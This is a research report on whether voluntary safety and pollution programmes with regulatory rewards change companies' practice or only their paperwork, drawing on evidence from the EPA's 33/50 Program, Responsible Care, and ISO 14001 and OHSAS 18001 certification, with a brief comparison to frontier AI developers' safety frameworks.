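# Do voluntary safety commitments with regulatory incentives change what developers do, or only what they document?

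## How voluntary safety schemes work, and how to tell practice from paperwork

A voluntary safety scheme is a programme that companies are free to join or leave, and in which they promise to do more than the law requires. Since the 1980s, governments, trade associations and standards bodies have run such schemes to cut pollution, prevent injuries at work and make products safer. In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from leading AI developers. Much of the research concerns pollution, partly because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run dozens of these programmes. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of that research, puts the number of government environmental schemes at perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union.

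Voluntary schemes let a company pick its own cheapest way to improve, and an agency can often start one without waiting for the legislature. The schemes do cost money (the EPA spent about $352 million on its own schemes in 2006), but the larger worry is that they produce little besides plans, policies and certificates. Coglianese and Nash treat a scheme's effect as the number of firms that join multiplied by how much the average member changes because it joined. Judging that change takes an outcome measure, which tracks the harm itself, such as emissions or injuries, rather than counting plans and procedures.

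### The parts of a scheme

Voluntary schemes differ in who sets the terms. In a public voluntary programme, the government sets them and invites firms to sign up. In a negotiated agreement, the government and firms bargain over them, and in a unilateral scheme, an industry or a single firm writes its own. Schemes that offer a reward usually have three parts. First, the company registers and accepts the conditions. It then undergoes a third-party audit, a check by an organisation that is neither the company nor the regulator. If the auditor formally states that the company meets a written standard, that statement is a certification. Finally, a company that has met the conditions is in good standing and keeps its reward for as long as it remains so. In Mexico's Clean Industry program, for example, a plant hires an outside auditor to look for violations and agrees a plan with the government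 to fix them. When it completes the plan, it receives a certificate that exempts it from inspections for two years.

Many schemes leave out a part, most often the audit. Others audit the wrong thing. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* describes a Canadian industry code, Responsible Care, under which auditors check that a plant has every element of its management system in place but do not check its environmental performance.

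A regulatory incentive is a benefit that the state gives to members of a voluntary scheme. In the table below, the examples of inspections, exemptions and tax rebates come from Coglianese and Nash; penalties and liability from *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005); permits from Innes and Sam (2008); and deferral from Harrison.

| Regulatory incentive | Example |
|---|---|
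| Fewer inspections | EPA's Performance Track gave members low priority for routine visits |
| Lower penalties | Regulators in some US jurisdictions indicated that firms with certified environmental management would face lesser penalties |
| Protection from liability | About 25 US states shielded firms that promptly disclosed and corrected violations found in an audit |
| Exemption from particular rules | EPA's Project XL let firms replace some requirements with a better result reached another way |
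| Lighter administration | Performance Track members got faster reviews of water discharge permits |
| Money | Some European governments gave tax rebates to firms that agreed to use energy more efficiently |
| Deferral of a mandatory rule | Under negotiated agreements, a form prominent in Europe, governments often hold back a regulation that they threaten to impose if the agreement fails |

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it followed a stated standard. Public recognition differs from the other incentives because it doesn't change how the regulator treats the company. It can be a mention on an agency's website or a product label such as Energy Star, the EPA's mark for efficient appliances.

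### Why firms join

Recognition has value because outsiders cannot see how a factory runs. Boyd and Manson (2011), in *Attributing Benefits to Voluntary Programs in EPA's Office of Resource Conservation*, compare this problem to the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only for average quality, so the owners of good cars don't sell them. A trusted label lets a cleaner firm prove that it is cleaner and charge more for it.

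Potoski and Prakash build this into a theory of "green clubs". In economics, a club good is one that many people can enjoy at once but from which the owner can exclude outsiders, like a private swimming pool. A scheme's reputation fits this definition because one member's use of the logo does not stop another from using it, and non-members may not use it at all. A firm could clean up alone and keep any savings that followed, so those savings cannot explain why it would benefit from joining. Membership adds the shared reputation, and the club works if that reputation is valuable enough to make firms take action they would not otherwise have taken. Membership no longer distinguishes a firm once every firm has joined. Firms can also join, use the logo and skip the work, which damages the reputation that honest members work to maintain.

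Relief from regulation attracts the companies that inspectors watch most closely, because they have the most to gain from an inspector's goodwill. Coglianese and Nash report that members of voluntary schemes tend to be larger than other firms, release more toxic chemicals and already face more regulation. Managers' values also affect whether a company joins, though they are harder to measure.

The remaining motive is to head off a mandatory rule. The background threat is the inspection, penalty, lawsuit or new rule that a company expects if it does not behave well voluntarily. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter who bargain under the threat of legislation. If a law would cost the firm 100 and has a 30% chance of passing, the firm expects to lose 30 without an agreement, so it will accept any agreement that costs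 less than 30. If the chance rises to 80%, it will accept one that costs up to 80. The regulator will settle for less clean-up than the law would bring, because the law may never pass. The model shows that with one firm there is always some agreement that suits both sides, but the amount of clean-up depends on the probability of legislation. A strong enough threat can bring clean-up to the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

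The bargain is harder with many firms, because each would like the others to do enough to prevent regulation. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) examines an industry that must meet a joint target or face an emissions tax, and finds that some firms still have reason to take part while the rest free-ride.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that firms can forestall a law by making it less worthwhile for citizens to campaign for one. Organising and lobbying take time and money. If a firm cleans up somewhat in advance, citizens have less to gain from a law, and they won't campaign if the remaining gain doesn't justify the effort. The paper also finds that firms cut toxic releases when the threat of regulation rose, as measured by membership of conservation groups. This is a rough measure, since the same people can boycott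 and sue, but other evidence points the same way. Harrison cites a European Commission survey in which about two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary agreements. Experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (*American Political Science Review*) suggest that the tactic works. Fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules, most strongly when every company in the industry took part.

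Harrison points out that a voluntary scheme may be cheaper for a firm because the firm can reach the same goal more flexibly, or because the goal is lower. Whether the public should mind depends on which reason applies, and a list of the scheme's members doesn't show that.

### Selection effects and decoupling

If a scheme's members have half as many accidents as other firms, membership may have made them safer, or the safest firms may have joined because they already met the conditions and could get the reward without changing anything. The change that membership caused is the programme effect, and a difference that existed before firms joined is a selection effect. Boyd and Manson report that more than half of the members interviewed from an EPA waste-reduction partnership said their companies had already been considering the projects they carried out under it. Joining still had some effect,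 since in some cases it sped a project up or kept it going through hard times, but that effect was much smaller than the total of what members achieved.

Comparing participants with outsiders can also understate a scheme's effect. Harrison notes that when a scheme pays a subsidy, the firms that sign up may be those that would have done least without it. She thinks overstatement is more likely in the schemes now common, which any firm can join on the basis of work it has already done.

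Decoupling means adopting a policy or certificate on paper without changing daily practice. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, traces the idea to a 1977 article by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan on organisations that adopt rules because outsiders expect them, whether or not the rules fit the work. Decoupling need not involve deceit. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that some firms decoupled on purpose, while others did so unintentionally as local units responded to outside pressure without coordinating across the firm.

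A company can also do everything it promised while the harm continues. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends. They distinguish it from the more familiar gap between policy and practice, and argue that it has become the more common and consequential of the two. Wijen describes a related trade-off. Where outsiders can hardly observe conduct or trace its effects, the people who run a standard guard against cheating with concrete, uniform rules that an auditor can check. But these rules fit badly with complicated problems that differ from site to site, so the rules meant to prevent empty promises can lead firms to comply in full without achieving the standard's goals.

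### A model of the choice

The following simplified model is this report's own, and its numbers are in invented units. It covers the simple case of a firm that can do the safety work or only document it. Let B be the reward for good standing, d the cost of the documents, s the cost of actually changing its practice, p the chance that someone catches a member complying only on paper, and F the added penalty if that happens. A firm that stays out of the scheme gets zero.

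A firm that joins in substance receives the reward and pays for both the documents and the change:

B − d − s

A firm that joins on paper saves s, but keeps the reward only if nobody catches it:

(1 − p)B − pF − d

Subtract the lower line from the upper one and what remains is p(B + F) − s. Real change pays at least as well as paper only if p(B + F) is at least s. Take F = 10, d = 2 and s = 6 throughout:

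| Reward B | Chance of being caught p | Joins in substance | Joins on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 12 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 12 | 3 |

At a reward of 10, real change breaks even with paper compliance at p = 0.3. Doubling the reward while detection stays at 0.1 makes membership far more attractive, but paper compliance remains the better option. The extra 10 units are worth 10 to an honest member and 9 to a paper one, so the gap between them narrows by only 1. In general, a larger reward adds its full value to the incentive to join, but only p times that value to the incentive to change conduct. For real change to match paper compliance at p = 0.1 through the reward alone, B would have to reach 50.

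The cost of documents, d, drops out of the comparison. A regulator who demands more documentation will deter some firms from joining, but gives those that do join no additional reason to change. The penalty F enters the condition the same way B does, but it doesn't attract firms, because it lowers a dishonest member's payoff without raising an honest member's. Many voluntary schemes have almost no F, because the worst they can do is expel the member. With F at zero and B back at 10, the required chance of detection doubles to 0.6.

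Firms also differ in s. One that already does what the scheme asks has s = 0, so it joins, collects 8 and changes nothing, which is a pure selection effect. Suppose s varies across an industry and B and F are both 10. At p = 0.1 every firm joins, because paper membership yields 6 whatever the firm's s, but only firms for which the change costs less than 2 make it. At p = 0.5 paper membership loses money, so firms with s above 8 stay out and the rest join and make the change. The lax scheme therefore attracts more members, but fewer firms change what they do. Coglianese and Nash describe a similar "participation paradox" in practice, in which schemes with the greatest benefits tend to have the fewest members because governments attach demanding entry conditions to valuable rewards.

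A background threat counts as part of B if only members escape it. If good behaviour by some firms lifts the threat from the whole industry, non-members benefit too, so the threat gives no firm a reason to join. The model leaves out a lot, including honest firms that fail audits by mistake and firms that change only some of their practices.

### Separating the programme effect from selection

*Program Evaluation of Environmental Policies* (Coglianese and Bennear, 2005) describes an ideal evaluation. The evaluator would record each plant's pollution outside the scheme, travel back in time, enrol the same plant with everything else unchanged, and record its pollution again. The difference would be the programme's effect. Since nobody can observe both histories, every evaluation method estimates the missing one.

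The crudest estimate compares members with their own past, which credits the scheme with whatever else happened in the meantime, including new laws, new technology and factory closures. A better method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change among members with the change over the same period among non-members of similar size, industry and past record. If members' injuries fall from 100 to 70 while those of their matches fall from 100 to 80, the method attributes 10 of the 30 fewer injuries to the scheme. This removes any fixed gap between the groups and any trend they share, but not the effect of other unmeasured differences. Boyd and Manson give the example of a dynamic new manager, who might both sign the firm up and make it safer. They also note the opposite error, in which non-members copy what members learn and a useful scheme looks ineffective.

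Another approach is to find an instrument, a factor that makes a firm more likely to join a scheme but affects the outcome in no other way. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US facilities, of which 151 were certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. They first estimated how likely each facility was to join, then estimated how much of 2000 and 2001 it spent in breach of clean-air rules, correcting for that likelihood. Their instrument was the facility's toxic emissions in 1995 and 1996. They reasoned that American clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than quantities, so a plant's emissions should affect its compliance only through the decision to join. But heavy emitters may run more complicated plants, with more ways to break a rule. Potoski and Prakash report that their result does not depend on the instrument, but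 without it the estimate relies on an assumption about the statistical distribution behind firms' decisions to join, which is hardly more secure.

Random assignment would settle most of these doubts, because it is unrelated to how well a firm is run. Boyd and Manson think it poorly suited to voluntary schemes, because an agency cannot order a firm to volunteer and officials are reluctant to turn away eligible firms. But an agency can randomise which firms receive an offer. When they wrote, the EPA was running such a trial of compliance advice for car body shops, which was possible because the agency chose which shops to approach.

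Even a good comparison needs reliable data on outcomes, which is often missing. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring at all. Without such data, evaluators measure what they can, such as improved relations between business and government, and assume that the other benefits follow.

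Members' own reports are a poor substitute, because a company that joined to earn a reward or prevent a law gains from a flattering number and usually chooses what to report. Coglianese and Nash describe the US Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry. According to one study, its participants reported so selectively that they showed reductions while their emissions rose. A scheme's own files also rarely contain comparable figures for non-members. For such reasons, when Vidovic and Khanna (2011) evaluated an EPA programme on toxic chemicals, they set aside voluntary disclosures and used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register. Companies still supply its figures themselves, but the law requires them to report their releases whether or not they have joined a voluntary programme.

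## Pledges to cut chemical pollution: the 33/50 Program and Responsible Care

The 33/50 Program and Responsible Care were American programs in which companies promised to manage toxic chemicals better than the law required. The EPA ran 33/50 from 1991 to 1995 and asked companies across manufacturing to cut their releases of 17 chemicals. The chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988 as a code of conduct on pollution and safety. At first neither program audited its members, but researchers could use the Toxics Release Inventory to check whether companies kept their promises.

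### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. *Building on the Right to Know* (Puchalsky et al., 2022) describes it as an annual record of how much of each listed chemical an industrial site puts into the air, water and land. When 33/50 began, the inventory covered about 320 chemicals and applied to companies with ten or more employees. The inventory gives researchers figures for non-members and for members in the years before they joined.

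The register is an imperfect outcome measure because it counts pounds, and a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. Some researchers therefore weight each chemical by its toxicity. Publishing the data may also have changed what companies did. Vidovic and Khanna note that 33/50 started shortly after the EPA first released the data, so a company embarrassed by its own figures might have cut its pollution without making any pledge.

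### What companies promised under 33/50

The EPA wanted national releases of the 17 chemicals, among them benzene, lead, mercury and chloroform, to fall from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. In early 1991 it wrote to the 509 companies with the largest releases, which accounted for more than three quarters of the total. By 1995 it had invited 10,167 companies, and Innes and Sam report that 1,294 accepted, or about one in eight. But these companies had produced 58.8% of the releases in 1990.

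A company that joined had to file a plan for reducing its releases. The EPA did not require a numerical target, though more than 82% of members set one. A company that missed its target or dropped out faced no penalty. In return, members received some technical help and public recognition. Vidovic and Khanna list a certificate of appreciation for joining, a mention in the annual reports, and a certificate of environmental achievement for members that eliminated their releases or cut them by more than 100 million pounds. This recognition was probably not worth much. Innes and Sam found little evidence that the wider public noticed it, and even a researcher needed some effort to get the members' names.

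The EPA reported that the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. The National Academies used 33/50 as an example of how hard it is to evaluate a voluntary programme, even one that meets a numerical goal. The goal was national, so cuts by non-members counted towards it, as did any cuts that members would have made anyway.

### Why the estimates of 33/50's effect conflict

Members usually cut their releases more than non-members did, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which companies or plants are compared. The first and fourth rows of the table come from Innes and Sam, who took the first from EPA statistics. The other rows come from Vidovic and Khanna.

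| Groups compared | Years | Fall among those that pledged | Fall among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reporting companies | 1990–96 | 59.3% | 42.9% |
| 1,287 member and 6,143 non-member companies | 1991–95 | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| 197 member and 171 non-member companies, publicly traded only | 1991–95 | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| 118 member and 94 non-member manufacturers, average of each firm's own change | 1991–95 | 50.4% | 33.9% |
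| Plants of member companies: 1,060 that pledged individually and 5,751 that did not | 1991–95 | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| Plants of publicly traded member companies: 126 that pledged individually and 1,908 that did not | 1991–95 | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Among the publicly traded companies in Vidovic and Khanna's sample, members and non-members cut pollution by about the same percentage. When private companies are included, members cut 11 percentage points more than non-members, almost entirely because non-members in the larger group cut less than the publicly traded non-members did.

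None of these rows corrects for a selection effect, which is where the published evaluations come in. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied firms in the US chemical industry, corrected for the kind of firm that joined, and concluded that the programme had significantly reduced releases. Innes and Sam put the size of that estimate at less than 19%. (Madhu Khanna, who wrote with Damon, and Neha Khanna, who wrote with Vidovic, are different economists.)

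In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) objected that the analysis had left out the general downward trend and so credited membership with part of it. The effect disappeared when they accounted for time.

Like Potoski and Prakash, Innes and Sam corrected for each firm's likelihood of joining, and they found a larger effect than Khanna and Damon had. They followed 319 manufacturing firms, with 1,257 plants, from 1989 to 1995 and estimated that membership cut releases by more than 45% of members' average level in 1990.

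The timing makes that figure harder to interpret. Between 70% and 85% of the effect came in 1992, the first full year after firms joined. The program could have produced such an early drop, because some changes, such as switching cleaning solvents, are quick, and 1992 was the deadline for the first target. But emissions would also have dropped sharply that year if firms had joined when they had a clean-up project nearly finished. Innes and Sam's correction should remove that kind of selection, though it relies in part on the same kind of statistical assumption as Potoski and Prakash's.

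#### Companies or plants

The EPA counted a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, studied individual plants but had no list of those that had made a commitment, so she treated every plant of a member company as a participant. Like Vidovic and Khanna, she found no reduction that she could attribute to participation. If only a few plants at each company took part, averaging them with the others would hide much of the effect.

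For their later paper, Vidovic and Khanna obtained a list of the plants that had individually told the EPA of their commitment. They compared 126 of these with 1,908 other plants from the same set of 197 member companies. They reasoned that every plant in a company shares the good publicity, so a plant gained nothing extra by making its own commitment. The comparison therefore tests whether a pledge works when the plant gets no particular reward for making it.

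If head office joined and then told all its factories to cut pollution, the plants that had pledged and the plants that hadn't would improve together, and this comparison would show no effect. So Vidovic and Khanna's result doesn't rule out a company-wide change of the kind Innes and Sam found.

Their estimates are also less precise than the paper's title and conclusion suggest. The effect of participation is not statistically significant in two of the three main versions of the analysis. The third, which accounts for inspections, shows a statistically significant fall in releases, although the paper concludes that there was no association in any case. Converted from logarithms, the first estimate is that participation lowered releases by about 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 75% reduction to a 29% increase. This range is too wide to establish that the pledge had no effect.

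Bi and Khanna (2012) also used plant-level participation but concluded that the program reduced releases. According to Vidovic and Khanna, an earlier version of that study compared participating plants with all eligible plants, including those whose parent companies had never joined, and found a significant decline. Vidovic and Khanna made the same wider comparison with 8,583 plants and found no significant effect. When they also used Bi and Khanna's statistical method, participating plants appeared, if anything, to have released more. The two teams studied nearly the same question using the same federal register, and their results apparently differ because of how they matched plants to owners and which records they kept.

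#### Cuts made before anyone joined

The 1988 baseline let companies count reductions they had made before the EPA wrote to them. A plant that released 100 tonnes in 1988, 70 in 1990 and 50 in 1995 would have met the 50% target, but 30 tonnes of its 50-tonne reduction would have come before the program existed.

The evidence is mixed on whether firms joined because they were already close to the goal, as critics suspected. Between 1988 and 1990, the future members in Innes and Sam's sample cut their releases by 18.5%, while the firms that stayed out cut theirs by 35.5% and so had already passed the first target when the scheme opened. Innes and Sam also found some sign that firms with smaller past cuts were keener to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from technical help. Vidovic and Khanna found no link between a plant's past cuts and its decision to pledge among the plants of member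 companies, but in their wider sample, plants that had already reduced their releases were more likely to take part.

The choice of chemicals also made the total reductions look larger. Two of the 17 were already being phased out under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty on the ozone layer. Releases of all 17 fell by 52% between 1990 and 1996, but by 45% when those two are excluded. Releases of the other chemicals in the register fell by only 25%, so something did make companies cut the 33/50 chemicals faster. But non-members also cut their releases of the same 17 by 42.9%, and they must have had reasons other than membership. Possible explanations include forthcoming rules on hazardous air pollutants and techniques learned from members.

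#### Waste that goes somewhere else

A plant can cut its releases by using less of a chemical, capturing and treating the waste, or shipping it to another company. An evaluator who counts only releases from the plant's own chimneys, pipes and landfill would record solvent sent away for treatment as a complete reduction. The EPA's goal covered off-site transfers as well as releases, so Vidovic and Khanna included waste sent elsewhere for treatment, storage or disposal. Neither way of counting shows whether the plant produced less waste in the first place. Gamper-Rabindran pointed out that the EPA had encouraged companies to prevent pollution, but that they may have met its target by recycling more.

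*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2018) tracked which pollution-reduction methods about 12,000 plants adopted. While 33/50 was running, participants adopted more methods than non-participants, both to prevent waste at its source and to recycle, recover or treat it afterwards. After 1995, they stayed ahead only on recycling, recovery and treatment, and within that group they shifted towards treatment. The EPA had counted every pound removed equally towards the target, whatever method a company used, which gave members no reason to choose prevention when treatment was easier.

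These results suggest that participants changed their practices, not only their documents, and that the change outlasted the program. They are weaker evidence that membership caused the change, because participants also adopted more of these measures for chemicals that 33/50 did not cover. Participants may have applied what they learned to those other chemicals, or they may have been plants that would have adopted such measures anyway.

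### Fewer inspections for members

The EPA told companies in 1992 that joining the 33/50 Program would bring no relief from enforcement and that declining would bring no extra scrutiny. Innes and Sam tested this claim using records of Clean Air Act inspections and enforcement actions.

Firms under pressure from regulators were more likely to join. An enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points, in a sample where roughly half the firms joined. Innes and Sam found no evidence that firms joined to attract environmentally minded customers, since companies that sold directly to the public were no more likely to join.

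By 1995, membership had reduced inspections by 26% or 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%, compared with what members would otherwise have faced. Enforcement was rising for everybody at the time. The share of non-members' plants that faced an enforcement action in a given year rose from 6.1% before the scheme to 10.6% during it, while the share of members' plants rose from 5.2% to 7.5%.

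Innes and Sam estimated that only about 6% of the fall in inspections came from lower releases, which might justify fewer visits. The rest was associated with membership itself. Taken at face value, this means a company that signed the pledge and changed nothing would still have received most of the reduction in inspections.

Innes and Sam interpret the fewer inspections for participants as an implicit bargain, and argue that such rewards, carefully used, are what make voluntary schemes work. Vidovic and Khanna instead treat 33/50 as a test of a scheme that offers individual plants neither rewards nor penalties. The inspection records cannot show that officials intended a reward. Inspectors with limited time may just have assumed that a company on the EPA's list needed less watching, which would have benefited the company just as much.

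### Responsible Care before outside auditors

In 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing more than 2,500 people and permanently disabling some 50,000, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. Another of the company's plants, in Institute, West Virginia, had a leak soon afterwards. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado write in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013) that the Chemical Manufacturers' Association adopted the Responsible Care code in 1988 to improve the public's opinion of the industry and because it expected stricter regulation. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the code a condition of membership. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that about 100 companies were participating in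 2002 and that they produced around 80% of the industry's output.

The state offered no reward for joining, but the companies had a strong common interest because an accident at one chemical firm makes people think worse of the others. Barnett and King studied this spillover in the US industry in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. They found that one firm's accident did more harm to other firms after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. The industry's reputation could therefore benefit whether or not an individual factory became any cleaner. This gives each member a reason to leave the expensive work to the rest. In *Policing Pollution*, a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, Cunningham (1994) identified such collective action problems as a central weakness of Responsible Care.

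The association had few means of preventing this. Members assessed their own progress against the codes. In 1996 it added voluntary peer reviews, in which reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems but did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. The association could expel a company for ignoring the code, but Vidovic and colleagues cite research from 2000 that found it had never done so.

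*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published by King and Lenox in 2000, is the best-known evaluation of this period. Vidovic and colleagues list it among studies linking participation to worse environmental results, and report its argument that trade associations' schemes lack the implementation, monitoring and reporting procedures that would bring improvement. Lenox based his findings on register data from 1987 to 1996. He told the Duke Chronicle that the outcome was "a black eye for the chemical industry", and that some large companies, such as DuPont, had made efforts to improve but the wider record cancelled out their contribution.

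Gamper-Rabindran returned to the question with Stephen Finger in 2013, using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. Because companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, they used the characteristics of a company's other plants as an instrument for its decision. A company with several heavily polluting plants elsewhere has more reason to join, and those plants should not affect emissions at the plant under study. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to roughly four years of average reductions.

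Membership may have led plants to pollute more by reducing outside pressure, because neighbours and regulators trusted members and asked fewer questions. But the method could also be at fault. Plants with the same owner often make similar products with similar equipment under the same managers, so the other factories may help predict this one's pollution after all. The research gives good reason to doubt that the early code reduced pollution, but the claim that it caused a 16% increase depends more heavily on the method being sound.

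### The different result for accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They examined 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in Responsible Care reduced accidents. The scheme had the same members and the same lack of outside checks as in the pollution study.

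To deal with selection, they used the pressure that companies faced from pollution regulators. This pressure makes a firm more likely to join Responsible Care, and they argue that it does not directly affect whether a given plant has an accident. That assumption is questionable, because a plant that fits better valves and looks for leaks to satisfy an air-pollution inspector has probably also made an explosion less likely.

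Still, there are reasons to expect a code to reduce accidents more than routine emissions. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation of the research, puts the industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A company bears much of that loss itself, in wrecked equipment, lost production and injured workers, whereas most of the harm from its routine emissions falls on the people who breathe them. Accidents are also difficult to hide when they kill someone or put three people in hospital, the threshold at which companies had to report them to the federal safety agency. And accidents had given the industry its bad reputation. The safety improvements the code asked for were therefore already in companies' interest, and the code may have helped companies make them.

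### The industry's reply and the move to certification

In 2002, the American Chemistry Council announced a redesign of Responsible Care, explaining in part that the law had caught up with the code. Legal requirements covered only 13% of the code's activities when it began but 75% by 2002, and companies that had adopted the practices had little left to improve. This partly defends the early scheme, because if the law gradually obliged non-members to do what members were already doing, a comparison in later years would understate what the code had achieved. But it does not explain why members' plants would have polluted more than similar plants outside the scheme, and it concerns companies' activities rather than the resulting pollution.

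In response to the complaint that members assessed themselves, the association introduced third-party audits. It said the audits were part of a drive to increase credibility and public confidence. It also required members to disclose environmental information on its website.

From 2005, every member had to obtain certification, completing the first audits by the end of 2007 and renewing every three years. Accredited firms audit the company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. They check that the company has a management system covering areas such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency response, and that it can show progress. Companies may choose a version that also certifies them to ISO 14001. Neither version sets a limit on emissions.

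This change makes a natural test because the members and their code stayed largely the same while audits began at a known date. If members had been neglecting their promises because nobody checked, their emissions should have started to fall faster than those of other chemical plants after 2005. Vidovic and colleagues expected this result when they began their research.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared the plants of Responsible Care members with other US chemical plants, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, and the result held when they changed their assumptions.

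In their 2013 draft, which used a slightly larger sample, the gap between members and non-members narrowed significantly in pounds after certification began, but not when measured as a rate of decline. Members' plants polluted more to begin with, which is enough to produce this pattern, so the narrowing in pounds could easily be mistaken for an effect of certification. If a member's plant releases 200,000 pounds, a non-member's releases 100,000, and each cuts its releases by a fifth, the gap shrinks by 20,000 pounds. The draft also contained hints of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have taken several years to have an effect.

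The test has some weaknesses. The association announced the change three years before the audits started, so conscientious members may have improved early, and their progress would count in the "before" period. In the draft, the researchers also left out plants that moved in or out of the scheme. That keeps the comparison clean, but it means they could not measure whether the audit requirement drove out companies that would have failed. These auditors, like those Harrison described in Canada, checked management systems rather than emissions, so the result does not show that outside checks in general are useless.

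Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants over the same years and found that certification did not significantly change how often members had accidents or how severe they were, either. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. If the early code had already reduced accidents without auditors, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran concluded, the auditors may also have had less neglect to find.

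## Certified management systems: ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001

From 2005, Responsible Care members had to hire auditors to examine their management systems, and companies in many other industries pay for similar audits. A management system is the set of routines a company uses to identify its risks, decide who will deal with them and check that they have. ISO 14001, the environmental standard, dates from 1996, and OHSAS 18001 covers injuries and illness at work. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, trace OHSAS 18001 to a group of certification bodies from 15 countries, whose work the British Standards Institution published in 1999. The firms that would sell the audits therefore helped to write the standard. Its successor, ISO 45001, appeared in 2018.

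These standards are the closest precedent for the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Management systems and safety frameworks both consist largely of procedures, and in both the company sets its own objectives.

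### Auditing a system and auditing a result

A company that wants ISO 14001 certification starts with a written environmental policy. It then sets objectives, makes particular people responsible for them, trains staff, writes procedures and monitors progress. It audits itself, senior managers review the findings and order corrections, and the cycle repeats. OHSAS 18001 works the same way but starts from the hazards to workers.

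Neither standard sets a maximum level of emissions or injuries. A paint factory that releases 200 tonnes of solvent a year and one that releases 20 could each set an objective of a 2% cut and obtain the same certificate. If the dirtier factory misses its objective, the auditor checks whether managers noticed, looked for the cause and did something about it, rather than measuring the solvent against a limit. Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee on occupational health and safety, acknowledges in LRQA's podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system* that certification does not require any particular level of safety.

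The standards are designed this way partly because they have to fit almost any workplace. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, mention protective measures as different as replacing ladders with scaffolding on building sites and preventing bullying in offices, and no single limit would cover both.

According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2021), certification auditors interview managers and workers and inspect the workplace as well as reviewing documents. They spend more days at larger and more complicated sites, return every year for a surveillance audit and repeat the full audit every three years. They can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops managing its risks soundly. However, the company hires its own auditor, which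 creates a conflict of interest.

Madsen and colleagues describe how a certified management system is supposed to prevent injuries. The audit exposes weak procedures and the company improves them. Better procedures lead to better physical protection, such as quieter machines or barriers against falls, and fewer workers get hurt. With decoupling, the procedures improve but the physical protection doesn't. Even if the company installs the protection, injuries may not fall, which is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described.

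Most studies compare injuries or emissions at certified and uncertified companies without examining the steps between certification and those outcomes. Madsen and colleagues examined those steps using survey answers from 4,202 Danish workplaces. They scored each workplace separately on its procedures and its practical prevention, and certified workplaces scored higher on both. A small group of certified workplaces had strong procedures but little practical prevention, which suggests decoupling, and another small group made considerably less effort overall than uncertified workplaces did. Managers and employee representatives at the workplaces supplied the answers, so they may overstate efforts at all workplaces, but that bias seems unlikely to explain the two small groups.

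### ISO 14001 and pollution

The best-known favourable evidence comes from Potoski and Prakash's study of American clean-air compliance, discussed earlier. They concluded that certified facilities complied better than they would have without joining, even after allowing for past compliance. In a companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), they examined more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities had cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The "weak sword" is ISO 14001's limited power to monitor and punish members, which gave the researchers reason to expect shirking.

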